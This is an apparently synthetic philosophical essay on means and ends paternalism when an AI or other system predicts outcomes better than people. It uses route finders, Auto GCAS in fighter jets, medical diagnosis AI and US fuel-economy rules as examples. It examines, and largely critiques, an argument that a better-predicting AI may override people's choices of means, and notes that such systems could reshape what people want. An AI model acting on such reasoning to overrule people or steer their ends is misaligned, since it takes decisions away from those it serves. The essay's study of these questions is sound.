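# Means Paternalism and Ends Paternalism When an Agent Predicts Outcomes Better Than People Do

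## The distinction, and the argument from better prediction

Paternalism is acting to influence or override a person's choice for that person's own good, out of distrust of the person's judgment about it. Examples include a state fining motorists who don't wear seatbelts and a doctor keeping bad news from a patient. Means paternalism accepts a person's ends, the things the person wants for their own sake, and corrects only how the person pursues them. Ends paternalism replaces or overrides those ends. Many liberals defend means paternalism but reject ends paternalism, and their defence relies on evidence that people make predictable mistakes in getting what they want. Software that predicts the results of people's choices better than they can would seem to strengthen that defence. Newer questions are whether it does, and whether people's ends remain untouched once the software can also change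 what they want.

### Definitions

Most philosophers writing about paternalism start from Gerald Dworkin's definition, which has three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z if Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X acts without Y's consent, and X acts only because X believes Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

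Most of the problems come from the requirement of interference. Dworkin finds it hard to tell whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills because he might kill himself. The requirement also excludes nudges, which change how options are presented but leave them all open. An employer who enrolls workers in a pension unless they opt out has taken nothing away from them, yet critics of nudging still object to this as paternalism.

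Two looser definitions cover such cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, counts a government as paternalistic when it doubts that people's choices will serve their welfare and tries to change those choices for their benefit, whatever tool it uses. Sunstein writes only about governments but grants that doctors, employers and banks can be paternalists too. The economist Julian Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, restates a definition from an earlier book with Bill New: an intervention is paternalistic if it is meant to address a person's failure of judgment and to further that person's own good. Both definitions drop the requirement of interference and instead require distrust of the person's judgment, as the philosopher Bart Engelen (2018) points out in *Paternalism Revisited*; without that requirement, any kind act would count as paternalistic.

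Merely telling people the truth is not ordinarily paternalism. In Mill's widely used example, a traveller is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. An onlooker may shout a warning or, if there is no time, seize the traveller. Le Grand finds it a little odd that only the seizing should count as paternalistic, since both acts have the same aim, and suggests that the difference lies in whose judgment settles the matter. After a warning, the traveller still decides. An AI system that only reports its forecast therefore needs no special permission. The question of permission arises when the system steers people's choices, withholds or selects information, or overrules their decisions.

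Dworkin calls means paternalism "weak" and ends paternalism "strong", and he describes the difference as one between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who tries to jump from a window believing that he will float to the ground. If the man wants to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would restrain him.

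"Soft" and "hard" mark a separate contrast, which has two versions. For most philosophers, soft paternalism protects people who are not acting voluntarily or do not know what they are doing, and hard paternalism overrides people who are acting voluntarily and do know. Sunstein, like most economists, draws the line by the burden on the chooser. In his sense, soft paternalism is easy to resist, while hard paternalism works through mandates, bans and penalties. He treats the difference as a continuum, on which a $500 fine for smoking is much harder than a rule that shops must keep cigarettes out of sight. This report uses Sunstein's sense below because it is the useful one for discussing how strongly a measure pushes people.

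The two contrasts cut across each other, and Sunstein fills in the four combinations with examples:

| | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | Fuel-economy labels | Automatic enrolment in a particular political party |
| **Hard** | Fuel-economy standards | Criminal ban on same-sex relations |

Sunstein would have governments stay in the top left-hand cell unless strong evidence on costs and benefits supports something firmer, and avoid the right-hand column. Most people would probably find an unwanted party enrolment, which falls in the top right-hand cell, more offensive than a fuel-economy standard, even though a citizen could undo the enrolment with a form and no carmaker can opt out of the standard. An easy opt-out does not by itself make interference with ends acceptable.

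### What a better predictor changes

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a compact way of stating what is at issue. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action open to the person and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o|a) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that *o* will happen if the person takes *a*. U(o), the utility of *o*, is a number for how much the person wants that outcome. The two numbers are multiplied for each possible outcome, and the sign Σ means that the results are added up. By this standard, a person chooses well if they take the action with the highest total.

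A better predictor has better values for P. A means paternalist puts those values in place of the person's own, leaves U to the person, and pushes towards whichever action then comes out on top. An ends paternalist changes U. (People also go wrong with sound values for both, by putting off the best action or forgetting it, and means paternalists claim those failures as their business too.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller at the bridge gives 10 points to arriving on time and 8 to arriving late by the long way round. Believing the bridge sound, the traveller scores crossing at 10 and sets off. The onlooker knows that the bridge has an even chance of collapsing, an outcome the traveller would rate at −1,000. Crossing then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000), or −495, which is worse than the long way's 8. Only P differs between the two calculations. Engelen adds the case of a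 traveller who has come to the bridge in order to die. Learning that the bridge is unsafe gives that traveller no reason to turn back. On Engelen's account, a means paternalist would not intervene, but an ends paternalist would.

The formula does not classify errors as clearly in Le Grand's example of Jane, an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. Jane may underestimate the risk of lung cancer, which is an error in P that information can remedy. She may care less about her later years than about the present, but Le Grand sees no ground for calling that preference wrong. Or she may know the risk but misjudge how bad the disease would be for her because she cannot imagine living with it at 65. Le Grand counts this last error as one about means and thinks it can justify intervention, but in the formula it looks like an error in U. The classification depends on how we describe the outcomes.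 If *o* is "lung cancer at 65", correcting Jane means changing the utility she assigns to it. If *o* also includes how much she will suffer, she has to forecast the suffering too, and the error is in P. This makes it hard to classify errors in forecasting what people will enjoy or regret as errors about means or ends.

### Why defer to the chooser at all

The classic case for leaving people alone is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce an adult only to stop that adult from harming others. A benefit to the adult's own health or character is "not a sufficient warrant". In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin found two arguments behind the principle. The first is the utilitarian argument that interference tends to do more harm than good, and the second rests on the value of free choice itself. Dworkin held that the utilitarian argument can establish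 only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban, because it depends on facts that could turn out otherwise.

The most important of those facts is who knows what. Mill argued that even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false and which it will often misapply to individuals even when they are true. People also care more about their own lives than strangers do, so they have more reason to make good decisions about them.

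Friedrich Hayek made a related but broader argument against central economic planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces scattered among many people. A shipper knows of a half-empty vessel, for example, and a foreman knows the quirks of one machine. Because much of this knowledge of time and place never enters any statistic, no central authority can collect it, and Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people on the spot. Unlike Mill's paternalist, who misjudges one person's life, Hayek's planner lacks the necessary data, and unlimited powers of calculation would not supply it.

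Sunstein restates the point as an objection to his own programme. Officials lack information that individuals have, and may be wrong about people's ends and about the best way to reach them. He replies that individuals also err, in ways that psychologists can document. They give too much weight to the present, overlook product features that sellers hide, are too optimistic and misjudge probabilities. But officials share these weaknesses, as Sunstein admits, and lobbyists also influence them. Le Grand and New therefore allow a government to substitute its judgment only where people have chosen the wrong means and the government could do better. The second condition is often the harder one for human officials to meet.

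Machines now comfortably meet this condition for some tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which it also presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO is an AI system that works through a medical case by asking questions and ordering tests. The figures given here appear in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases it scored 80% against the physicians' 47%, and its tests cost an estimated third to half as much as theirs. The researchers built the cases from records, so the comparison covers only diagnostic reasoning, not the rest of a doctor's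 work with a patient.

A diagnosis identifies a disease, and the likely results of each treatment depend on which disease it is. Better diagnosis therefore gives better values for P, but it does not determine which treatment the patient should want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that surgery for a throat tumour gives an 80% chance of survival but destroys the voice, while radiotherapy gives a 60% chance and preserves it. Two patients both rate death at 0 and survival with a voice at 100. One rates survival without a voice at 90, so surgery scores 72 and radiotherapy 60. The other, perhaps a singer, rates it at 60, so surgery scores only 48 and radiotherapy is the better choice. No improvement in the diagnosis will lead these two patients to choose the same treatment, and neither has made a mistake.

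### The argument and its weak points

Put together, these pieces yield an argument that an AI system, or any other superior forecaster, might have a limited right to correct people:

1. Others should defer to a person's choices about his or her own life because, and so far as, that person knows better than they do what will serve it.
2. The machine now predicts better than the person what each available action will lead to.
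3. Predicting outcomes better does not amount to knowing better what the person should want.
4. So the machine may correct the person's choice of means, and nothing else.

Premise 1 is open to objections from autonomy. Mill himself wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best because it is "his own mode", whatever its other merits. Kantians, as Dworkin describes them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them merely as means to their own good. If people's superior knowledge was never the reason to defer to them, then knowing more doesn't permit an agent to overrule them, even about means. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, describes this as treating freedom of choice as a kind of trump card, and answers that employees rarely feel insulted by automatic pension enrolment.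 This answer is fair for soft measures that serve ends people already have, but much weaker for mandates. The formula can include a milder version of the objection. Being overruled and losing the chance to learn from a mistake are both part of the outcome, and people may give both a low U. Correction could still be worthwhile, but only if its benefits outweighed both.

Hayek's argument bears on premise 2. A forecast can be accurate for drivers in general and wrong for one who prefers the slower road for its scenery, because the forecaster doesn't know about that preference. The argument protects the individual less as a system can observe more, and a phone that records its owner's movements and purchases observes a good deal. The premise also leaves out motive, since a company with an excellent forecast may report it selectively.

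Some critics think Premise 3 is too modest. Le Grand and New defend it by arguing that ends are matters of value, which evidence can neither support nor refute. The economist Acland (2018) calls their framework flawed because it limits justified paternalism to means. Engelen likewise thinks people can be wrong about their goals, judged by other goals that matter more to them. His example is someone too lazy to get up for a job interview. The wish to stay in bed is a rival goal rather than a faulty means to getting the job, and the person would like help overcoming it. If Engelen is right, an agent that knows a person well enough might be able to correct some of their ends as well.

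Someone could also accept all three premises but not the conclusion. Removing a reason to defer does not by itself establish a right to intervene, and Dworkin thinks it very implausible that benefit to the person alone could settle whether an act is permissible. "Correct" is also broad enough to cover both a choice engine (Sunstein's term for an AI system that recommends or selects options while correcting for missing information and bias) and a route finder that forces the car down the fastest road.

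Another difficulty is that the boundary between means and ends depends on how a person's end is described. Sunstein concedes that if the end is "for life to go well", every form of paternalism concerns means, and that if the end is to smoke this cigarette now, perhaps every form concerns ends. The argument also assumes that the person's ends, U, stay fixed while the machine improves the predictions, P. A system that talks with a person every day, or chooses what that person sees, may change U. The action it recommended may then score highest by the person's new ends even though it scored badly by the old ones.

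## A route finder and a fighter jet that can overrule the person steering

A route finder does not affect where its user wants to go, which makes it a favourable case for the argument from better prediction. Sunstein uses the GPS navigator as the model for means paternalism. The driver enters a destination and the device proposes a route, which the driver can ignore, but at a serious risk of defeating his or her own purpose. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein would like similar help in many other areas of life, and says it should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

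Sunstein also imagines a GPS that forces the car to take the best route, as a test for hard paternalism about means. He does not find the idea entirely attractive, because some drivers enjoy certain scenery or feel nostalgic about a longer road. But he thinks it might appeal to some people at some times and places.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny that an ordinary GPS is paternalistic. In a passage from their book *Escaping Paternalism*, quoted by Econlib, they point out that drivers almost always choose to use the device themselves. They ask whether consulting a map is paternalism too, since a map also simplifies the territory to make things easier to find. If all helpful advice counts, they argue, calling something paternalism does little to identify which interventions should worry us. Their own tests include whether people imposed the intervention on themselves, invited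 it or can refuse it, and whether it informs or manipulates them.

Rizzo and Whitman are right about the ordinary GPS. A driver who switches one on distrusts his or her own knowledge of the roads, and nobody else is acting on distrust of the driver. Their point does not apply to a coercive GPS that someone else has installed, but it does make the ordinary device a weak precedent for the coercive one. The popularity of a GPS that people choose and can ignore is poor evidence that they would accept a compulsory one.

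### Exact travel times, uncertain ends

Take a driver who is about to set off on the slower of two roads. The route finder has exact travel times for both, and the fast road would save 10 minutes. It has no information about why this driver might prefer the slow one. Let there be a 70% chance that the driver cares only about time, and a 30% chance that the driver values the slow road at 40 minutes, perhaps because it follows the coast. (The numbers are invented.)

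If the device forces the car onto the fast road, a driver who cares only about time gains 10 minutes. A driver who loves the coast also saves 10 minutes but loses something worth 40, for a net loss of 30. On average, forcing the fast road yields

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 minutes

The driver would have done better without the device. If it instead displays both travel times and leaves the choice open, the driver who cares only about time switches roads and gains 10 minutes, while the other stays on the coast and loses nothing:

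0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7 minutes

The forecast is perfect in both cases, so the 9-minute difference between the two results arises entirely because the device lacks information about what the driver wants.

A defender of the coercive GPS could object that real drivers are less sensible than this. Even with both times in front of them, some will stick to the wrong road out of habit or misplaced faith in a short cut. Let *e* be the probability that an informed driver takes the road that is worse by his or her own standards. Displaying the times then yields

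0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 30 × *e* = 7 − 16*e*

Drivers who chose by tossing a coin would average −1, still better than the −2 from forcing them. Forcing gives a better average only if informed drivers choose wrongly more than 56% of the time.

That result depends heavily on how many drivers love the coast. If only one in a hundred does, forcing yields 9.6 minutes on average and displaying the times yields 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so forcing does better once the error rate *e* exceeds about 3%. The case for compulsion therefore depends on the forecast, on how sure the paternalist can be of the person's end, and on how badly the person would use the information.

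A more advanced device might predict which drivers love the coast and force each driver onto the road it expected them to prefer. In the original example, this again yields 7 − 16*e*, but *e* is now how often the device misjudges drivers' preferences. To match the simple display, the device would have to make this mistake no more often than informed drivers choose the wrong road for themselves, and its accuracy about travel times is no evidence that it could.

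Sunstein imagines an extreme case in which a government has direct access to all of people's concerns and gives them accurate information about each one. He concludes that this government would deal only with means and would not be paternalistic. But even this government only informs people and leaves the choice to them.

### A system that takes the controls

The US Air Force already uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can overrule pilots to stop them from flying working aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target, or pass out because a tight turn drains blood from their brains. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

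*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) explains how the system predicts a crash. An onboard computer uses the jet's mass, configuration and available thrust to model an escape in which, after a short delay, the jet rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs. The computer also scans a stored map of terrain heights and builds a profile of the ground ahead from the highest point at each distance. It then compares the escape path with this profile, allowing for errors in both, and commands the escape at the last instant.

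Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, warn the pilot by moving toward each other as the danger grows. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot takes over and flies the escape maneuver. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The student's F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds while the instructor, in another jet, repeatedly radioed for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the student's jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the system had recovered the jet.

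A display of accurate information could not have helped this student. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* why earlier systems, which gave only warnings, were insufficient. Warnings are prone to false alarms, which erode pilots' trust. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may not recognise it or may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

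The designers nevertheless set strict limits on when the system may act, using three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that under the first rule the system may switch itself off, for instance when it cannot verify its readings of the aircraft's orientation. The second rule protects the pilot's work, such as flying low, attacking ground targets and keeping close formation. Intervening earlier would leave more room for error, but it would also interrupt pilots who had the situation under control.

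The developers asked pilots to fly at terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort, to find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying them. The pilots then rated their anxiety, so that the testers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting interval a "nuisance budget". It starts when pilots would stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and ends when the sharpest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval, so its timing depends on both a physical forecast and evidence from pilots' behaviour about when they would accept help.

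The developers found it harder to decide whether a pilot should be able to overrule the recovery once it had begun. Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing changed the team's attitude, because even a slight push in the wrong direction during a recovery could send the aircraft through its minimum safe altitude. The version in service does have an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and Lyons and colleagues note that pilots can also turn the system off.

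The manufacturer counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by Auto GCAS since it entered service in late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave those figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Twelve rescues are a small sample, but Shapiro also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure.

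### Why the pilot's end is clear

Almost no pilot has a preference comparable to loving the coast in the route example. Hitting the ground ends every project a pilot has, so the system needs no information about what those projects are. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the system's first rescue, which pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack moments before impact. The pilot presumably wanted to hit the target, but very few pilots would want to do so if it meant flying into it.

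Auto GCAS acts only after a conscious, oriented pilot would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). By then, the pilot's failure to pull up is further strong evidence that the pilot is not choosing to fly on. A driver who stays on the slow road, however, may be choosing to, since a driver who loves the coast would do the same.

A pilot who meant to crash would be an exception, like Engelen's traveller who comes to the unsafe bridge to die. Auto GCAS cannot recognise such a pilot and would stop the attempt unless the pilot had turned it off. This error would be very rare, and most people would think the system could make worse ones.

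The intervention also lasts only a few seconds and leaves the pilot free to resume the mission, whereas a coercive GPS would take over the whole journey. Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that the pilots it rescues usually do not realise that they were not flying the plane.

Even so, Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much could fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots instead take greater risks, perhaps ones they would not defend on reflection, they will lose some of the safety gained from better prediction.

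### Do the means belong to the person too?

So far the objection to compulsion has been that the paternalist may be wrong about the person's end. Some philosophers object even when the paternalist is right, because they think choosing how to pursue one's ends is as much a person's own business as choosing the ends.

Seana Shiffrin developed an influential version in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000). On her account, a paternalist substitutes their own judgment or agency for another person's, in a matter that is legitimately the other person's to control, because they regard their own as superior. This account applies to means and ends alike. Suppose a taxi passenger asks for the coast road because she thinks it is quicker, but the driver knows the motorway is quicker and takes it without telling her. The passenger wanted only to save time and has saved it,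 but she can still complain that the driver had no right to ignore her request.

LSE's *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a better-informed adviser. In its example, Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at deciding where Ursula should study, and influences the decision. Ursula may well agree that Tina is the better judge of such things, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide choices that mainly concern Ursula. If this is right, premise 1 of the argument from better prediction is false, because it bases deference to a person on that person's superior knowledge.

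Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) makes this demand more precise by distinguishing two ways in which what a person wants can decide what others do for that person's good. Suppose a taxi passenger asks for the coast road, which is slower. The driver might agree because refusing would make the passenger miserable, which would outweigh the time saved by a faster road. The passenger's will is then "substantively decisive", because it outweighs the other considerations bearing on the passenger's welfare. Or the driver might agree because the passenger's request settles the matter. The passenger's will is then "structurally decisive", and the driver does not weigh it against the lost time at all. Groll thinks that competent adults are entitled to this second kind of treatment in matters of their own good.

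This exposes a limit in the formula for expected utility. A planner that subtracts a penalty for overruling the person still makes the person's will only substantively decisive, because a large enough expected benefit will outweigh the penalty. To satisfy Groll, the planner would need a separate rule that excludes whatever the person has refused, regardless of its expected utility. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, reports that Groll regards overriding a competent adult in this way as always a violation of the adult's rights. The wrong is "pro tanto", which means it always counts against the act, but weightier reasons could still justify the act.

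Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most direct challenge to Shiffrin and Groll. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first person's directives than by working those reasons out alone. A patient who knows nothing of pharmacology does better by taking the dose on the label than by calculating one. The directive then replaces the patient's own calculation rather than being one more factor in it. Raz called this kind of reason exclusionary because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

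As Van Oosterum observes, Groll's account uses much the same mechanism as Raz's. But Groll holds that the person's will excludes the helper's opinion about what would be good for that person, while Raz holds that a legitimate directive excludes the person's own opinion about what to do. The two views conflict when a competent adult refuses directions that they would do better to follow.

Raz's test fits the ordinary GPS well. A commuter in a strange city who turns left when the arrow points left, without checking the map, acts on their own reasons better than they would by choosing the route themselves. Because the test applies to each person and subject separately, the same device can have authority over the commuter and none over the person who loves the coast. The test also depends on how well people would do without obeying, and they do better once they have the forecast. In the first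 route example, the driver who could see both travel times gained 7 minutes and needed no orders. Sharing a machine's predictions therefore weakens the case for its authority over anyone able to use them. The case remains strong when there is no time to explain or the person cannot follow the explanation.

Raz gives less support for permitting means paternalism than he may seem to. His test concerns whether people have reason to follow a directive, and it would take a further argument to show that anyone may lock the steering wheel when they decline. Raz also did not think that wanting something is enough to give a person reason to pursue it, so under his test a sufficiently wise authority could in principle direct people's ends as well as their means.

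Raz limited the authority with an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, a machine that matched couples very accurately would not gain the authority to assign spouses, even to people who wanted a happy marriage above all else. Under this exception, choosing one's own means can have value, but the value varies from case to case. Few people care about choosing their own lane on the way to work, but a traveller exploring a new country may care a great deal about choosing the road. Someone who never chooses may also lose the ability to choose well.

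Consent removes much of the disagreement. In his later essay, Sunstein distinguishes making a choice from deciding whether to make it, and argues that respecting someone's wish not to choose is not paternalistic. Drivers who buy a self-driving car have chosen to leave the steering to the car, and neither Shiffrin nor Groll needs to object to that.

Raz's test and Groll's view conflict again if pilots cannot turn Auto GCAS off. On Raz's test, pilots who would do better with the system always on have reason to accept an order to leave it on. On Groll's view, a clear-headed pilot who turns it off has made a decision about his or her own safety, and the system's better forecasts do not entitle anyone to reverse that decision for the pilot's sake. The Air Force would also have a financial reason to remove the off switch, because it owns the aircraft. Shapiro cites an internal estimate that each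 dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of airframes. Nobody else has a similar stake when a driver is alone in his or her own car on an empty coast road, so anyone who locked the steering there could appeal only to the driver's own good.

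## Fuel-economy standards and New York's limit on large sodas

US law has required carmakers to meet fuel-economy standards since 1975, originally to save fuel and reduce dependence on foreign oil. Each company must reach a set average, in miles per gallon, across the vehicles it sells, so it can still sell pickups that use a lot of fuel if it also sells enough efficient cars. Buyers can choose any car on sale, but the standards affect which models are offered and at what prices, and buyers cannot opt out of those effects. Burning less fuel also benefits other people, and a rule that protects others needs no paternalistic defence. Yet most of the benefit that officials counted in 2012 went to the buyers themselves.

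*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) summarises the official projections for the standards covering 2011 to 2025. The government expected the standards to cost $125 billion. It valued the benefits to other people, mainly less climate damage, cleaner air and greater energy security, at $61 billion. It also expected $540 billion in private savings, mostly on petrol. Without those savings, the projected costs would have exceeded the benefits by $64 billion.

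Economists usually assume that buyers who turn down a bargain have a reason, so regulators who force them to save money need to explain why they weren't already saving it. In 2012 the Department of Transportation offered a behavioural explanation, suggesting that buyers dislike the immediate loss of a higher price, give too little attention to long-term savings, and may not have fuel costs in mind when they choose a car. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, thinks that counting buyers' savings is hard to justify on standard economic grounds but plausible on behavioural ones. If buyers want to keep their total costs down but overlook some of those costs, a well-designed standard gives them the lower total costs they wanted.

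On this account, the regulator corrects the buyer's forecast of what a car will cost and leaves the buyer to decide how to weigh money against legroom or acceleration. But a fleet-wide standard affects a buyer who forgot about fuel in the same way as one who worked out the fuel bill and still wanted the bigger engine. The second buyer is in much the same position as the driver who loves the coast road.

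### The savings in 2025 and 2026

The current US government gives much more weight to what people buy. In December 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, proposed lowering them and then raising them by at most half a per cent in most years (*The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, 2025). In the final rule, signed in September 2026, NHTSA says its earlier policy caused "regulatory distortions" that led carmakers to design vehicles that didn't match market demand. The rule was due to take effect on 30 November. The agency expects it to produce an average of 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, compared with a previous target of 50.4 mpg, according to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*.

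The government now stresses the purchase price. NHTSA estimates that the change will make the average new vehicle about $1,290 cheaper (National Law Review, *A New Road Ahead*, 2026). Financial Express points out that a cheaper car may still cost more to own because it can burn more petrol over its lifetime. In comments opposing the proposal, the California Attorney General called the savings for new-car buyers "illusory".

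Whether buyers gain depends on how many years of fuel savings one counts. Suppose an efficient car costs $1,290 more than a less efficient one and saves $400 a year in petrol. The $400 figure is invented, and the calculation ignores interest. Over two and a half years the car saves $1,000, so the buyer is $290 worse off. Over ten years it saves $4,000, and the buyer is $2,710 better off.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. Two of the four scenarios in the accompanying analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), leave out fuel costs after the first two and a half years. This makes sense if buyers care little about later fuel bills and the government should defer to them. But if buyers simply overlook those bills, leaving them out builds the buyers' mistake into the calculation. In the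 same analysis, EPA lists "consumer myopia" among the market failures that a good model should consider, but also welcomes an end to requiring cars that consumers would not like to purchase.

### Telling buyers what fuel will cost

Both governments relied on a claim about buyers that an experiment can partly test. If people choose thirsty cars because they don't know or don't think about the cost of fuel, telling them should lead them to choose more efficient ones. Allcott and Knittel ran two such experiments, with funding from an alliance between Ford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (Ford had no control over the data or the analysis.)

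In the first, research assistants with tablets approached customers at seven Ford dealerships and asked which cars they were considering, how far they drove and how long they expected to keep the car. The tablet then showed a randomly chosen half of the customers what each car would cost them in fuel, per year and over the whole period of ownership. It also translated the difference into familiar purchases, such as 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. The second experiment gave similar information to members of an online survey panel, who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Months later, the researchers asked participants what they had bought. The final samples included 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the panel.

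Only 47% of the dealership customers and 33% of the online group gave answers that correctly ranked their two favorite cars by fuel use. Yet the information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. With 90% confidence, the results rule out an average improvement of more than 1.08 mpg in the dealership experiment and 0.29 mpg online. After the researchers reweighted the samples to resemble new-car buyers nationally, those limits rose to 3.14 and 0.62 mpg.

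To compare these figures with the standards, Allcott and Knittel built a simple model of the car market. In the model, the best standard for dealing with buyers' misperceptions raises average fuel economy by as much as fully correcting those misperceptions would. The actual standards called for about 5.7 miles per gallon (mpg) more than the 2005 average by 2016, and 16.2 mpg more by 2025. Even the most generous limit from the experiments is well below both figures. The model does not count benefits to other people, which might justify part of the difference.

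The result weakens the claim that buyers choose the wrong car out of ignorance, but does not refute it. Some buyers may have forgotten what they had learned, since only 48% of the informed dealership customers later remembered receiving any information. Information also may not make buyers less impatient. Online participants who had not seen the fuel costs said they would pay an average of $464 for an extra 5 mpg, which would have saved them about $266 a year. They apparently wanted their money back in less than two years, although most people keep a car longer than that. Answers to hypothetical questions deserve some caution, but these fit the idea that buyers give little weight to later savings.

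If impatience explains the purchase, the standards are harder to defend. Not knowing what the fuel bill will be is an error about means, but caring less about a bill because it is six years away may be an error or simply a preference, and the purchase alone does not show which. Le Grand, discussing the young smoker Jane, saw no ground for calling such a preference wrong.

### Labels that single out one feature

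Sunstein has doubts even about labels, which seem safer because they inform buyers and leave every car on sale. US officials once proposed giving each car a letter grade for fuel economy, but dropped the idea partly because buyers might take an "A" as a verdict on the whole car. Sunstein has a different worry, which would remain even if every buyer understood the grade. By grading cars for fuel economy but not for acceleration, stylishness or colour, the government encourages buyers to care more about fuel economy than they otherwise would, and so has some influence on their ends.

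The government in his thought experiment, which has access to all of a person's concerns, avoids this problem. It would tell a car buyer about the fuel bill, the acceleration, the comfort of the back seat and anything else that buyer cared about, without singling out any concern. Real labels have to select some facts and present them in a particular way, and a yearly fuel cost may affect a buyer differently from a five-year one.

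Sunstein thinks a label about money intrudes only slightly on people's ends, because they already care about money. It may not intrude at all if fuel costs are the only thing they lack information about. That seems right for fuel labels, but it would be less reassuring if the same adviser chose which facts a person saw in every part of life, because many slight changes of emphasis could add up.

The experiments on car buyers also show that singling out a feature can make people consider it less important. Immediately after seeing their fuel costs, the online participants rated the importance of fuel economy about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Allcott and Knittel could not fully explain this, and the effect had disappeared by the later survey.

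### How broadly to describe an end

Sunstein's other, more serious difficulty is that the classification depends on how one describes the end. If the end is a good life, a ban on cigarettes, a compulsory exercise class and a law against an unpopular religion could all count as means paternalism, as long as their supporters believed these measures made lives better. If the end is smoking this cigarette now, even hiding the matches counts as ends paternalism.

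The expected-utility formula suggests a partial answer. U assigns a number to each complete outcome, including both the pleasure of smoking and the illness that may follow. Describing the person's end as "a good life" leaves open how to weigh the two, so paternalists can fill in their own weights, while "this cigarette now" omits the illness. An intervention counts as means paternalism only if it uses the weights that the person actually gives to everything at stake. The law against the religion fails this test, at least for believers who value their faith more than whatever the law was supposed to give them. But the test requires the paternalist to know those weights and assumes that the person has a single set of them.

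People often don't. In Sunstein's example, someone wants to smoke, drink and eat a great deal at one time and later wishes that none of it had happened. The conflict can arise even when the person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose that a large soda gives someone pleasure worth 10 today and does harm worth 12 in later years, and that this person counts anything in the future at half its value. (The numbers are invented.) At the counter, the soda scores

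10 − 0.5 × 12 = +4

and the person buys it. A week earlier, both the pleasure and the harm lay in the future, so the same soda scored

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1

and the person would have preferred not to buy it. A better forecast would not resolve the disagreement, because the person knew the same facts on both occasions.

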